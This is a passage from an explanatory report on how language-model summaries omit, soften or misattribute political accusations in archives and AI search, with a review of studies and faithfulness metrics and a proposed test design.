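A reader who doubts a summary can open the original if she knows it exists. When an archive or search engine selects results based on summaries, a distorted summary can keep her from finding the original.

Suppose an archive records a radio program in which the host accuses Senator Hale of taking bribes. The program might reach a historian like this:

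1. Software transcribes the recording.
2. A language model summarizes the transcript in 50 words.
3. The archive saves the summary as the program's catalogue entry.
4. A search engine indexes the entry, which means that it lists, for each word, the entries containing it.
5. The historian searches the catalogue, or asks an assistant that searches it for her and summarizes what it finds.

If the summary says that the host "raised concerns about Hale", the word "bribes" isn't indexed, and a search for "Hale bribes" won't return the program. Many search engines also match texts by meaning, so they could connect "bribes" with "payoffs", but "raised concerns" doesn't refer to bribery at all.

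The archive can easily correct the summary at step 2, while the transcript is at hand and nothing else depends on the wording. By step 5, the historian has no reason to suspect a mistake, because the search results don't show that a program is missing. Correction is harder still when other catalogues have copied the entry, and impossible once the archive has deleted both the recording and the transcript.

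Each kind of distortion affects later searches differently.

| Distortion in the catalogue entry | Effect on a later search |
|---|---|
| The entry omits the bribery charge | A search for the charge misses the program |
| The entry softens "took bribes" to "faces questions" | The program turns up among mild criticism of Hale |
| The entry credits the host's charge to a guest | A search for the guest returns an accusation she never made |
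| The entry invents supporters of Hale | A search for Hale's defenders returns a program without any |

### What a search over summaries can miss

Suppose that 500 of an archive's 10,000 broadcasts contain an accusation of bribery, and that the summaries keep it in 60% of those cases. A search of the summaries alone can find at most 300 of the 500. The other 200 are among the 9,700 broadcasts that the search didn't return, and make up about 2% of them. If a historian checked 100 of those 9,700 at random, she would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding no accusations and concluding that her search had been complete.

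How much these omissions matter depends on what a researcher wants to know. If she only needs to establish that someone made a charge, repetition helps her. Suppose five broadcasts repeat the charge and each summary independently has a 60% chance of including it. The chance that at least one summary includes it is then 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). But she has only a 60% chance of finding the broadcast that made the charge first, and a count of accusations based on the summaries will be too low.

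Comparisons between political sides can also be wrong. Suppose that 250 of the accusations are against Democrats and 250 against Republicans, and summaries keep 70% of one group and 50% of the other. The search would find 175 and 125, and the historian would report that one party faced 40% more accusations than the other, although both faced the same number.

Some search systems use a language model to judge whether each document is relevant to a query, and its judgments change when it reads summaries instead of full documents. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three standard collections of search queries and documents. GPT-4o wrote summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens, then rated each document's relevance on a four-point scale. The table compares the share of documents it rated irrelevant with the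 share that human assessors rated irrelevant after reading the full documents.

| Collection | GPT-4o, full document | GPT-4o, 80-token summary | Human assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-19 | 46.6% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| DL-20 | 56.7% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| RAG-24 | 21.1% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o rejected more documents in every collection when it judged summaries, mostly documents it had otherwise rated as marginally relevant. This brought its totals closer to the human ones. The summaries hardly changed which search systems ranked highest, so they seem to be an adequate substitute for full documents when comparing search engines.

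Relying on summaries is riskier when searching an archive for one accusation. A program that spends two of its 60 minutes on Hale is only marginally relevant, and summarizing such a document can remove it from the results. The passages in the DL-19 and DL-20 collections are also far shorter than an hour of radio, so a summary has less to leave out. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave inconsistent ratings. In DL-20, it rated 54% of full documents irrelevant, compared with 30% of the shorter summaries and 63% of the longer ones.

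### False trends in research

Researchers also use archives to measure how public debate changes over time. If an archive switches from storing full texts to storing only summaries, the broadcasts will seem to change at that point even if they did not.

The browser audit suggests how large this effect could be. Xia and colleagues found anger in 59.5% of the articles but in only 20.2% of Edge's summaries. A researcher who compared articles from before the switch with Edge-style summaries from after it could report that anger in the news had fallen by about two-thirds. If the archive later replaced Edge's model with Comet's, whose summaries showed anger in 40.6% of cases, anger would seem to double. An update to the same model could cause a smaller jump, and Xia and colleagues warn that the companies revise these systems continually.

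These are projections, since the audit covered web browsers and news articles rather than an archive's catalogue. The researcher's trend would be false even if the summaries left out anger only because they are short.

An archive can partly repair the break by keeping full texts and summaries for a while and scoring both. If summaries show anger about 0.34 times as often as full texts (20.2 ÷ 59.5), a later year with 17% angry summaries would correspond to about 50% angry full texts. The correction works only while the ratio holds, and a new model or a different mix of subjects could change it. It also doesn't show which calm summaries describe angry broadcasts.

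### Summaries of summaries

A summary often becomes the source for another one. An archive might summarize each program, combine those summaries into a weekly digest and let an assistant answer questions from the digest. If each of these three steps independently has a 0.7 chance of keeping a claim, the chance that all three keep it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

Real passes are not independent, partly because some claims are easier to keep than others. Suppose a set of programs contains 50 plain facts, each with a 95% chance of surviving a pass, and 50 accusations, each with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but the results after three passes are quite different:

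| | Facts left | Accusations left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After one pass | 47.5 | 22.5 | 70 |
| After three passes | 42.9 | 4.6 | 47.4 |

More claims survive than the simple calculation predicts (47 instead of 34), because the claims left after the first pass are mostly ones that models tend to keep. But accusations fall from half of the original claims to about a tenth of those that remain. A single average survival rate therefore exaggerates the total loss and hides how much of it consists of accusations.

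Length also matters, because a model that fits 40 summaries onto a page must drop much more than one that rewrites a single 50-word summary at about the same length. An early loss can also make a later one more likely. Once a summary of the transit column omits the $200,000, "sold out" looks like mere abuse, and the next model may drop that too.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. A model judge then checked what share of each version's claims the original text supported. The texts lost little accuracy through French and much more through Thai. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story had become that a bus was fined $50,000,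 and after 100, that a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

The same experiments show that losses can level off after the early rounds. When the researchers set the models' randomness close to zero, factual accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly over the first two round trips and then held steady. If each pass had added errors independently, accuracy would have kept falling. In the most complicated chain, which used four intermediate languages, the original supported only about 5% of the claims by the tenth round and 4% by the hundredth, so nearly all of the damage came in the first ten rounds. More restrictive instructions also reduced the losses.

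However, Mohamed and colleagues measured whether the source supported the claims in the output, but not whether the output kept the source's claims, so a chain could drop every accusation and still score perfectly. They asked the models to translate or rephrase text, never to shorten it, so the results are weak evidence of how many claims a chain of summaries would lose. The models were also small (seven to nine billion parameters) and are now old.

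Tone changes along these chains too. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six models and running each chain five times. They scored the texts for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language) and positivity. Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few rewrites. When the models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the spread of positive and negative texts stayed largely the same. A similar chain starting from the transit column might therefore lose "sold out" quickly but remain critical of Hale.

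To describe this kind of drift, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = a + b × initial score

If b is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text's score toward a resting point of a ÷ (1 − b), whatever its initial score. The closer b is to 0, the less the initial score affects the result of each chain. For example, if a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 would score 0.10 after one chain and 0.02 after a second, close to the resting point of 0.011.

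The pull was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, length or reading difficulty, and stronger when the models had more freedom, such as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it. The researchers also compared two models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and this training seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. That supports the idea that training contributes to softening, at least for insults.

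Long chains can make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reran the telephone experiment with 15 passes per chain, treats the results within each chain as dependent, because each message is a rewrite of the one before it. By that reasoning, 100 chains of 15 passes provide much less evidence than 1,500 independent rewrites would.

### What studies of AI search have measured

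Google shows AI Overviews, short answers that a model writes from several web pages, above its ordinary search results. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the search engine's 2.5 billion monthly users now see these answers first. An Overview can be wrong because the system picked poor pages or because it misreported good ones.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested how well the Overviews match the pages they cite. The study ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected an Overview for 13.7% of them. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

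| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support for the claim | 84.6% |
| Broader or implied support | 4.4% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements about the claim | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. On political topics, the figure was about 6%, though it comes from only 162 Overviews. Google showed an Overview for 7.5% of political searches.

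The true error rate is probably lower than 11%. The researchers could not collect pages from social media sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so claims from those pages counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote an answer and when the researchers saved the page.

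However, the test misses many distortions of partisan sources. It counts implied support as support, so an Overview could pass even if it states outright what a columnist only hinted at. Like any measure of claim support, it also can't detect an accusation that the Overview left out.

Readers may seldom discover these errors themselves. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They also found that about 30% of the websites an Overview cites don't appear on the first page of results, so a reader who skips the citations and scrolls down may never see those sites.

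Chatbots that search the web depend heavily on finding the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly, though accuracy fell when the researchers removed the answer options. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to retrieve the right source. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer.

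This makes errors in an index especially worrying. If a summary drops the bribery charge and the search engine relies on that summary, even a model that makes no errors of its own will miss the charge. Suzgun and colleagues' results for Hindi show what can happen when a system retrieves a substitute source, though they didn't test an index of summaries. The chatbots were 79% accurate in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often reported different details.

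A mistaken catalogue entry can also lead someone to ask a question with a false premise. A historian who reads that a guest accused Hale of bribery might ask an assistant why the guest did so. When Suzgun and colleagues put a subtle false premise in their questions, models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored only 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

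Partisan material can enter answers by design as well as by accident. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to test six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

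The AI summaries on search pages debunked most of the false stories, but they failed to challenge one more often than ordinary search links did, whereas chatbots failed less often than the links. Google's summaries usually debunked the story. Bing's usually didn't, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on few answers. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

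NPR tested factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the source, so a summary that correctly attributed a Kremlin article's claims to the article would fail unless it also challenged them. But in one of the failures, Meta AI misattributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The story came from a fake video that imitated the magazine, and the chatbot's response contained no expression of doubt until the sixth paragraph.

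Companies can correct answers once someone reports them. Bing no longer shows AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. This fixes those searches, but not the pages behind them or any copies of the earlier answers.

A study by the company Forum AI found worse results for election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The study also found that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that combined figure depends heavily on how strictly the graders define bias.

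Models often cite different sources, which limits how far an error on one page can spread. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November election. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources. Almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to candidates' campaign websites, which Claude almost never cited. This variety also makes errors harder to trace, because a correction that fixes one assistant's answer may leave another's unchanged.

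### Safeguards for archives

These studies measured unsupported claims, failed searches and repeated propaganda in products people already use. None tested an archive of model-written descriptions, so the 200 missing broadcasts and the false drop in anger are still projections. Archives, libraries and legislatures can still prevent much of the projected harm at little cost.

The most important safeguard is to keep the original and write every new summary from it. If an archive writes its catalogue entry, weekly digest and search answer separately from the transcript, a claim with a 70% chance of being included in a summary has that chance each time. If the archive instead writes the digest from the catalogue entry and the search answer from the digest, the chance of the claim reaching the search answer could fall to 34%. Working from the transcript takes more computing time because the model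 has to read the full text for each summary.

An archive should also index the full transcript, even if it shows users only the summary. Ten thousand hour-long programs contain roughly 90 million words, which take up about half a gigabyte as plain text, so storage is no obstacle. Copyright or privacy may prevent an archive from publishing the transcripts, but it could still search them internally and show users when the search terms occur.

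Full-text search has weaknesses too. Transcription software can mishear "Hale" as "hail", and a search for "Hale bribes" will also return programs in which someone denies the charge or jokes about it. If the search returned 1,500 programs and 500 contained a real accusation, the historian would have to sort through 1,000 irrelevant results, but she could find all 500. A search over summaries would give her a shorter list and no way to find the 200 programs it missed. It is probably best to search the transcript and the summary together, then display the summary beside the sentence that matched.

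Linking each claim in a summary to a passage in the source helps readers catch errors in those claims. If an entry wrongly attributes a bribery accusation against Hale to a guest, a link to that moment in the recording lets the historian hear that the host made it. The linked passage may not support the claim, though. Google's Overviews link to their sources and still contain unsupported claims. Links also can't reveal omissions, because only claims included in the summary have links.

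Labels on machine-written text are more useful to researchers than to casual readers. In the stop-sign experiment, telling people an AI had written the summary didn't protect their memories. But a label that records the model, its version, the date and the instructions would let a researcher exclude machine-written entries or check whether a sudden fall in anger coincides with a change of model. When archives replace an entry, they should keep the old version so people can see what earlier researchers relied on.

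Corrections need to reach every copy. If an archivist fixes a wrong name in a catalogue entry but the weekly digest still contains it, an assistant that reads the digest will keep repeating it. A record of which texts came from which summary would let the archivist find and correct every text with the error.

If a legislature publishes full transcripts of its debates, anyone can check a summary against the record. But the legislature still needs to index what every member said. Cunningham and colleagues found that models tend to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, so a search over summaries could make a member who usually speaks then look inactive.

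The case for model-written descriptions is strongest where an archive has no descriptions. Nobody can search for an accusation on a tape labeled only with a date, so a summary that keeps 60% of accusations is an improvement. Human cataloguers also leave things out, and a fair comparison would measure their omissions too. But an archive that accepts imperfect summaries has more reason to keep the tapes, since a better model or an archivist can describe them again later.

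## What current faithfulness measures detect and miss

An archive with 10,000 model-written entries has too many for people to check each against its recording, so it would probably use software to find the bad ones. Some measures compare a summary with a human-written one, some compare it with the source, and others compare only political labels. A measure that reliably catches wrong dates can still miss a weakened accusation.

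### Word overlap

The simplest measures count shared words. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the best-known set. They take a machine-written summary and a reference summary by a person, and produce a score from 0 to 1. Depending on the version, *ROUGE* counts the single words, word sequences or word pairs that appear in both. The most basic version is

score = shared words ÷ words in the reference summary

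Suppose a measure scores a summary by the share of the reference's words it contains, and the reference is "The columnist says Hale sold out riders". The summary "The columnist says Hale never sold out riders" contains all seven words and scores 100%, though it reverses the accusation. "The writer accuses Hale of betraying bus passengers" is faithful but shares only "the" and "Hale" with the reference, so it scores 29%.

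Word overlap with a reference summary can reveal an omission if the reference includes the missing claim. But an archive has no human-written reference for most of its recordings, and a reference may itself distort the recording.

### Entailment and alignment scores

An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates how likely it is that the first implies the second. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, used such models to compare a summary directly with its source. Their simpler version works in three steps:

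1. It pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and scores each pair from 0 to 1.
2. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest score, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
3. It averages those scores.

In one example, the three sentences of a summary have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The low score correctly identifies a sentence that the source doesn't support. When the model instead scored the whole summary against the whole document at once, it gave 0.91 and missed the error.

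Single sentences can lack context, though. If the columnist names Hale in one sentence and writes "He took $200,000" in the next, neither sentence fully supports "Hale took $200,000". AlignScore, a later measure, compares each summary sentence with chunks of the source article of about 350 tokens, or roughly 260 words. It keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*.

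AlignScore can still miss a misspelled name or penalize a correct number for its formatting. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a correct sentence about Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, scored 0.99, and misspelling her name as "Mari Louze" only lowered the score to 0.97. Writing "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft" cut another correct sentence's score from 0.98 to 0.02. A summary of the transit column could lose points for leaving the comma out of "$200,000". Wang and colleagues trained a new version on cleaner data and on examples with altered names and numbers. It gave the "Mari Louze" sentence 0.44 and the "2000 ft" sentence 0.86.

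Better training won't do much to help entailment measures detect softening, because a strong claim usually implies a weaker one. A columnist who accuses Hale of treachery has concerns about him, so an entailment score should pass a summary that says only that she has concerns. It should catch a summary that turns concerns into an accusation, because having concerns doesn't imply accusing him of treachery.

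These scores can also be higher when a summary omits attribution. If the column contains the sentence "Hale sold out riders", it fully supports a summary that repeats the sentence, even though the summary then states the columnist's opinion as fact. "The columnist says Hale sold out riders" is more faithful, but it could score lower because the column never mentions "the columnist".

### Sentence checks and slant labels

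A model judge can check each summary sentence against the whole source, as GPT-5.5 did in the browser audit. This can catch errors that depend on context, such as naming the wrong speaker. GPT-5.5 first had to rewrite each summary as self-contained sentences. Xia and colleagues had a person check 206 of these sentences, and 204 were accurate.

The audit's instructions told GPT-5.5 to ignore references to an article's author, type, format and outlet. That makes sense for trivial details, but a summary that presented an opinion column as a news report might not lose any points. The judge also only had to decide whether the article supported each fact, so "Hale sold out riders" could pass without attribution.

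Researchers run slant and stance classifiers on the source and the summary separately, then compare the labels. Of the measures here, only these classifiers directly test whether a summary softens or sharpens its source, but a changed label doesn't show which words caused the change or whether the summary dropped an accusation.

| Measure | What it compares | Can detect | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
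| Word overlap (ROUGE) | The summary and a human-written one | Some omissions | Reversed meanings and correct paraphrases |
| Entailment (SummaC) | Summary sentences and source sentences | Invented balance, sharpening | Omission, softening |
| Alignment (AlignScore) | Summary sentences and chunks of the source | Invented balance, sharpening, some attribution errors | Omission, softening, altered names |
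| Sentence checks by a model judge | Summary sentences and the whole source | Invented balance, sharpening, wrong speakers | Omission, softening, opinions stated as fact |
| Slant or stance classifier | The source's label and the summary's | Softening or sharpening that changes the label | Attribution errors and losses within one label |

### A perfect score without the accusation

A summary of the transit column that says only "The bill cuts 40 bus routes. It also funds bridge repair" has perfect claim support but doesn't mention Hale.

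Adding the accusation against Hale could even lower the score. If the two sentences score 0.98 each and a fair paraphrase of the accusation scores 0.70, the average drops from 0.98 to 0.89. In the example from Laban and colleagues, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985, as it should. But deleting a true accusation also raises the score if the model matches it poorly to the source.

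The audit's accuracy figure of 82.8% could therefore be exactly the same if every summary had left out its article's main charge.

Some measures can detect what a summary leaves out. Laban and colleagues describe methods that generate questions from a document and try to answer them from the summary. For the transit column, one question might be "Who gave Hale $200,000?" If the summary doesn't contain the answer, it has left something out. Methods that generate their questions from the summary check only whether the source supports what the summary says.

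*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. It replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as changing "road builders" to "bus companies", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall a lot if the summary mentions road builders and very little if it doesn't. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but someone still has to choose the facts to test.

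### Model judges and missing facts

Asking a model judge whether anything is missing works poorly in medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations, each with one correct note and one flawed one. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had added or altered content in the other 202. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing.

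Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt didn't produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did everything in one prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere, so a summary that mentions "the Hale donations controversy" in passing might escape detection too.

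Judges may do better on political columns, because a column's main accusation is more prominent than a single detail in a consultation. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

A list of facts is only useful if people agree on which ones matter. When two leading models graded the importance of medical details without guidance, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, though they were a different pair grading different details. Political claims could be harder to grade, since Hale's supporters might consider the bridge repair more important than the donations.

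### How the metrics perform on political summaries

Deas and McKeown report a failure of AlignScore in PoliSum. Llama-3.0-70B summarized left-leaning and right-leaning views of Attorney General William Barr's handling of the Mueller report on Donald Trump and Russia. The left-leaning summary accused Barr of deliberately misleading the public, and the right-leaning one said he had acted appropriately. Deas and McKeown found no noticeable errors in either summary, but AlignScore gave the left-leaning one 0.8 out of 100 and the right-leaning one 94.4. SummaC gave them similar scores, 22.2 and 24.4.

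They chose this pair as an illustration, but the whole collection shows a milder version of the same pattern. AlignScore averaged 41.0 for GPT-4o's left-leaning summaries and 51.8 for its right-leaning ones. For most models, AlignScore and SummaC were significantly higher on the right, while BLEURT and BERTScore, which use language models to compare a summary's meaning with a human-written reference, were significantly higher on the left. The human raters found no significant difference between the sides.

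Deas and McKeown suspect that the models behind these measures have political biases. The right-leaning summaries also copied slightly more from their sources, which might explain a little of the gap. Either way, a researcher who used only AlignScore could conclude that GPT-4o was more faithful to right-leaning sources, while one who used only BLEURT could conclude that it summarized left-leaning sources better.

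SummaC scores also seem to depend heavily on how much of the wording is copied from the source. Sentences taken directly from the passages scored about 89, while every model's summaries averaged between 23 and 30. A PoliSum summary has to combine about five passages in one sentence, so no single source sentence is likely to support all of it.

The team also built automatic scores for three parts of a perspective. For stance, a classifier compared each summary with its human-written reference. For the object of that stance, software compared key phrases in the summary and the passages. For intensity, a word list rated how arousing the charged words were in each. The scores ranked three models in roughly the same order as people did, but they were nearly useless for individual summaries. Kendall's tau between the scores and human ratings ranged from −0.10 to 0.09. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.09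 means that the score and the people ranked about 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only two people rated each summary, so noise in their ratings could explain some of the low correlation.

Ri and colleagues avoided that problem by building summaries whose correct scores they already knew. Annotators highlighted the main arguments in 50 sets of PoliSum passages, and a language model rewrote each highlight as a key point. The team created 370 test summaries from different mixtures of true and false key points. The false points either came from the opposing side or reversed a true point. If a source has five key points, a summary with three of them and one false point has a claim recall of 3/5 and a claim support of 3/4.

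The table shows how well each measure's scores correlated with the correct ones, and how often it picked the better of two summaries (chance is 50%). The team used separate versions of the model judge, ROUGE and BERTScore for each task.

| Measure | Recall: correlation | Recall: better summary picked | Support: correlation | Support: better summary picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.71 | 74% | 0.71 | 54% |
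| BERTScore | 0.53 | 82% | 0.37 | 66% |
| ROUGE | 0.47 | 78% | 0.33 | 71% |
| AlignScore | 0.26 | 50% | 0.65 | 77% |
| BLEURT | 0.09 | 53% | −0.01 | 53% |
| SummaC | 0.03 | 49% | −0.02 | 32% |

Ri and colleagues recommend the model judge for measuring recall and AlignScore for measuring support, although BERTScore, an older measure, picked the summary with higher recall more often than the judge did. AlignScore did no better than chance at that task, which is direct evidence that a good measure of support can miss omissions.

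The judge's success here is consistent with the medical results, because these test summaries could lack most of their source's main points, whereas each medical note lacked a single fact. A judge may be able to tell a thin summary from a full one without noticing that one charge is missing.

A correlation of 0.65 leaves room for large individual errors, so AlignScore's good result is consistent with its failure on the Barr summaries. The comparison also doesn't report whether the measures treated left-leaning and right-leaning summaries alike. Every false point was either an outright reversal or came from the other side, so the results don't show whether any measure detects softened wording, such as "accuses" becoming "raises concerns".

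### How far to trust the slant labels

To check GPT-5.2's labels, Xia and colleagues had two people label 25 of the audit's articles and their 75 summaries. The table compares the two people's labels with each other, and one person's labels with GPT-5.2's.

| Label | Two people agreed | GPT-5.2 and one person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | 79% | 80% |
| Stance toward Democrats | 93% | 92% |
| Stance toward Republicans | 86% | 82% |
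| Anger | 88% | 80% |
| Fear | 83% | 74% |

GPT-5.2 agreed with a person on slant about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But most texts in the audit are centrist, and if the sample had the same mix, a judge that always answered "center" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The macro F1 score corrects for this by giving every category equal weight, however rare it is. For each category, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average across categories. For slant it was only 0.47 out of 1, but the extreme categories could account for much of the shortfall. For example, F1 scores of 0.88 on center, 0.75 on left, 0.72 on right and zero on far left and far right would average 0.47. A random sample of 25 articles would contain hardly any from the extremes, so the low score is a better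 reason to distrust the far-left and far-right labels than the others.

Xia and colleagues also report a score of 0.90 on a measure that penalizes near misses less, and conclude that most disagreements were between neighboring categories. The score is less reassuring than it seems because, on a five-point scale, the measure counts mistaking a left-leaning article for a centrist one as only a quarter of the largest possible error, and the audit was meant to detect such shifts. The sample probably included about ten slanted articles, roughly five on each side, which is too few to show whether GPT-5.2 judges one side more accurately than the other.

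A more serious problem is that the judge in the center-collapse study, Gemini 3 Pro, overuses the label "center". Kennedy and colleagues report that this caused many of its disagreements with AllSides on full articles, and its macro F1 was 0.43. If it labels 60 of 100 left-leaning articles as centrist and then labels 60 of their summaries the same way, the summaries may have preserved the slant perfectly. Centrist labels on summaries therefore can't show by themselves that the summaries moved toward the center.

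Another judge would have helped little, since the best of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 0.46, and the other commercial models also favored "center". Some of those "center" labels may be correct, because AllSides' categories are coarse and an article labeled left can be written quite neutrally. The study's comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute figures.

### The politics of judges and raters

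Several judges can agree and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown different political leanings in its own tests. On a scale where positive numbers mean left and negative ones mean right, they gave a clearly left-leaning text an average of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. Their scores for the balanced text were very close together.

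That is only one balanced text, and it may have leaned slightly left. If the judges do read neutral writing as mildly left-leaning, comparing the scores of an article and its summary would largely cancel the bias, but using zero as the line between left and right would count a balanced summary as left-leaning.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of judge doesn't always matter. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored pairs of model answers about international conflicts for signs that they favored one country. A second judge from another company, GLM-4.7, ranked the models consistently with the first, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. But a judge that treats countries evenly may still favor an American party. Hiding names would also be less effective for a column about abortion or guns, where the arguments reveal which side the writer is on.

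Human raters' own politics may also affect how they judge a summary. People with strong views on opposing sides often see the same news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. A conservative and a liberal could easily disagree about whether "questions Hale's record" is a fair summary of an attack on him. Few, if any, studies of AI summaries have compared ratings from conservatives and liberals.

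The six political science students who rated PoliSum's summaries included five liberals, one moderate and no conservatives, so their finding that the summaries served both sides about equally well is less secure than it would be from a mixed group. Xia and colleagues report how often their annotators agreed, but not the annotators' politics. Two liberals might agree on 90% of labels, as might two conservatives, while a liberal and a conservative agree on only 70%. A study with two liberal raters would then report 90% agreement, and readers couldn't tell that conservatives saw the summaries differently.

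## Designing a faithfulness test for contested material

Every common measure misses some way of distorting a partisan text, so a good test needs several measures and carefully chosen sources. Researchers have tried most parts of the procedure recommended below, often on tasks other than summarizing, but few, if any, have combined them all to test summaries of partisan material.

1. State what the summary is for, who will read it and how long it can be. A one-line label on a search page can leave out the $200,000, but a catalogue entry probably shouldn't, so raters need to know which one they are marking.
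2. Choose sources from each political side, in several media and at several levels of anger, including extreme outlets and broadcast transcripts. Results for newspaper articles may not hold for a furious radio host.
3. Add mirrored pairs, which are texts that differ only in which political side is which. Real left-wing and right-wing articles differ in more than their politics.
4. Have raters with differing politics list each source's claims, speakers, stance and intensity before they see any summary. A rater who reads a fluent summary first may not notice what it left out.
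5. Run each source several times, in the product that readers actually use, and record refusals as results. Models vary from run to run, and discarding refusals can remove the hardest sources.
6. Score claim recall, claim support, attribution, stance, intensity and additions separately, because a combined score can hide a serious fault.
7. Compare any model judge with human raters on left-leaning and right-leaning sources separately. A judge that makes more mistakes on one side can create a political gap where none exists.
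8. Choose the main comparison in advance and report the difference between sides with a margin of error. Among dozens of comparisons, a few will show a gap by chance.

### Choosing the sources

Far-left articles were so rare in the browser audit by Xia and colleagues that a random sample would need about 18,000 articles to include 20 of them. Setting a quota for each kind of source takes much less work.

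Three political leanings, four media and three levels of intensity make 36 combinations, so 20 sources for each would total 720. If four raters each spent 20 minutes on every source, the reading alone would take 960 hours. A smaller team could start with two leanings and two media, as long as it kept the extreme sources.

Raters should judge the politics of each text rather than rely on its publisher's reputation. Huang and colleagues gave every article its publisher's rating, so a neutral report from a partisan outlet counted as partisan.

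Transcripts should be long enough to test whether a model drops claims. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, included US Supreme Court arguments and public debates with up to ten speakers, but cut the transcripts into short segments for most of their experiments. Raters should also hear the recording, since a transcript doesn't convey mockery.

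Mirrored pairs work best with invented politicians, because swapping real names can make an article false. The subject must also allow two versions that differ only in political side. A senator from either party could plausibly cut bus routes, but an anti-abortion column has no left-wing counterpart that is otherwise the same.

Each mirrored column should also have a calm version and an angry one, making four versions in all. This would help explain why Edge softened right-leaning articles so often. If Edge softened both angry versions equally and left both calm ones alone, heated language would be the likely cause. If it softened the Republican version more, whether calm or angry, the likely cause would be the column's politics.

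### The formulas

Raters give each claim in the source a weight of 3 if it is central to the author's case, 2 if it is important and 1 if it is minor. A claim that the summary states only vaguely counts for half its weight.

weighted claim recall = weight of the claims kept ÷ weight of all claims in the source

claim support = statements the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary

attribution accuracy = claims credited to the right speaker ÷ claims in the summary that need a speaker

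stance change = stance in the summary − stance in the source

intensity change = intensity in the summary − intensity in the source

refusal rate = refusals ÷ requests

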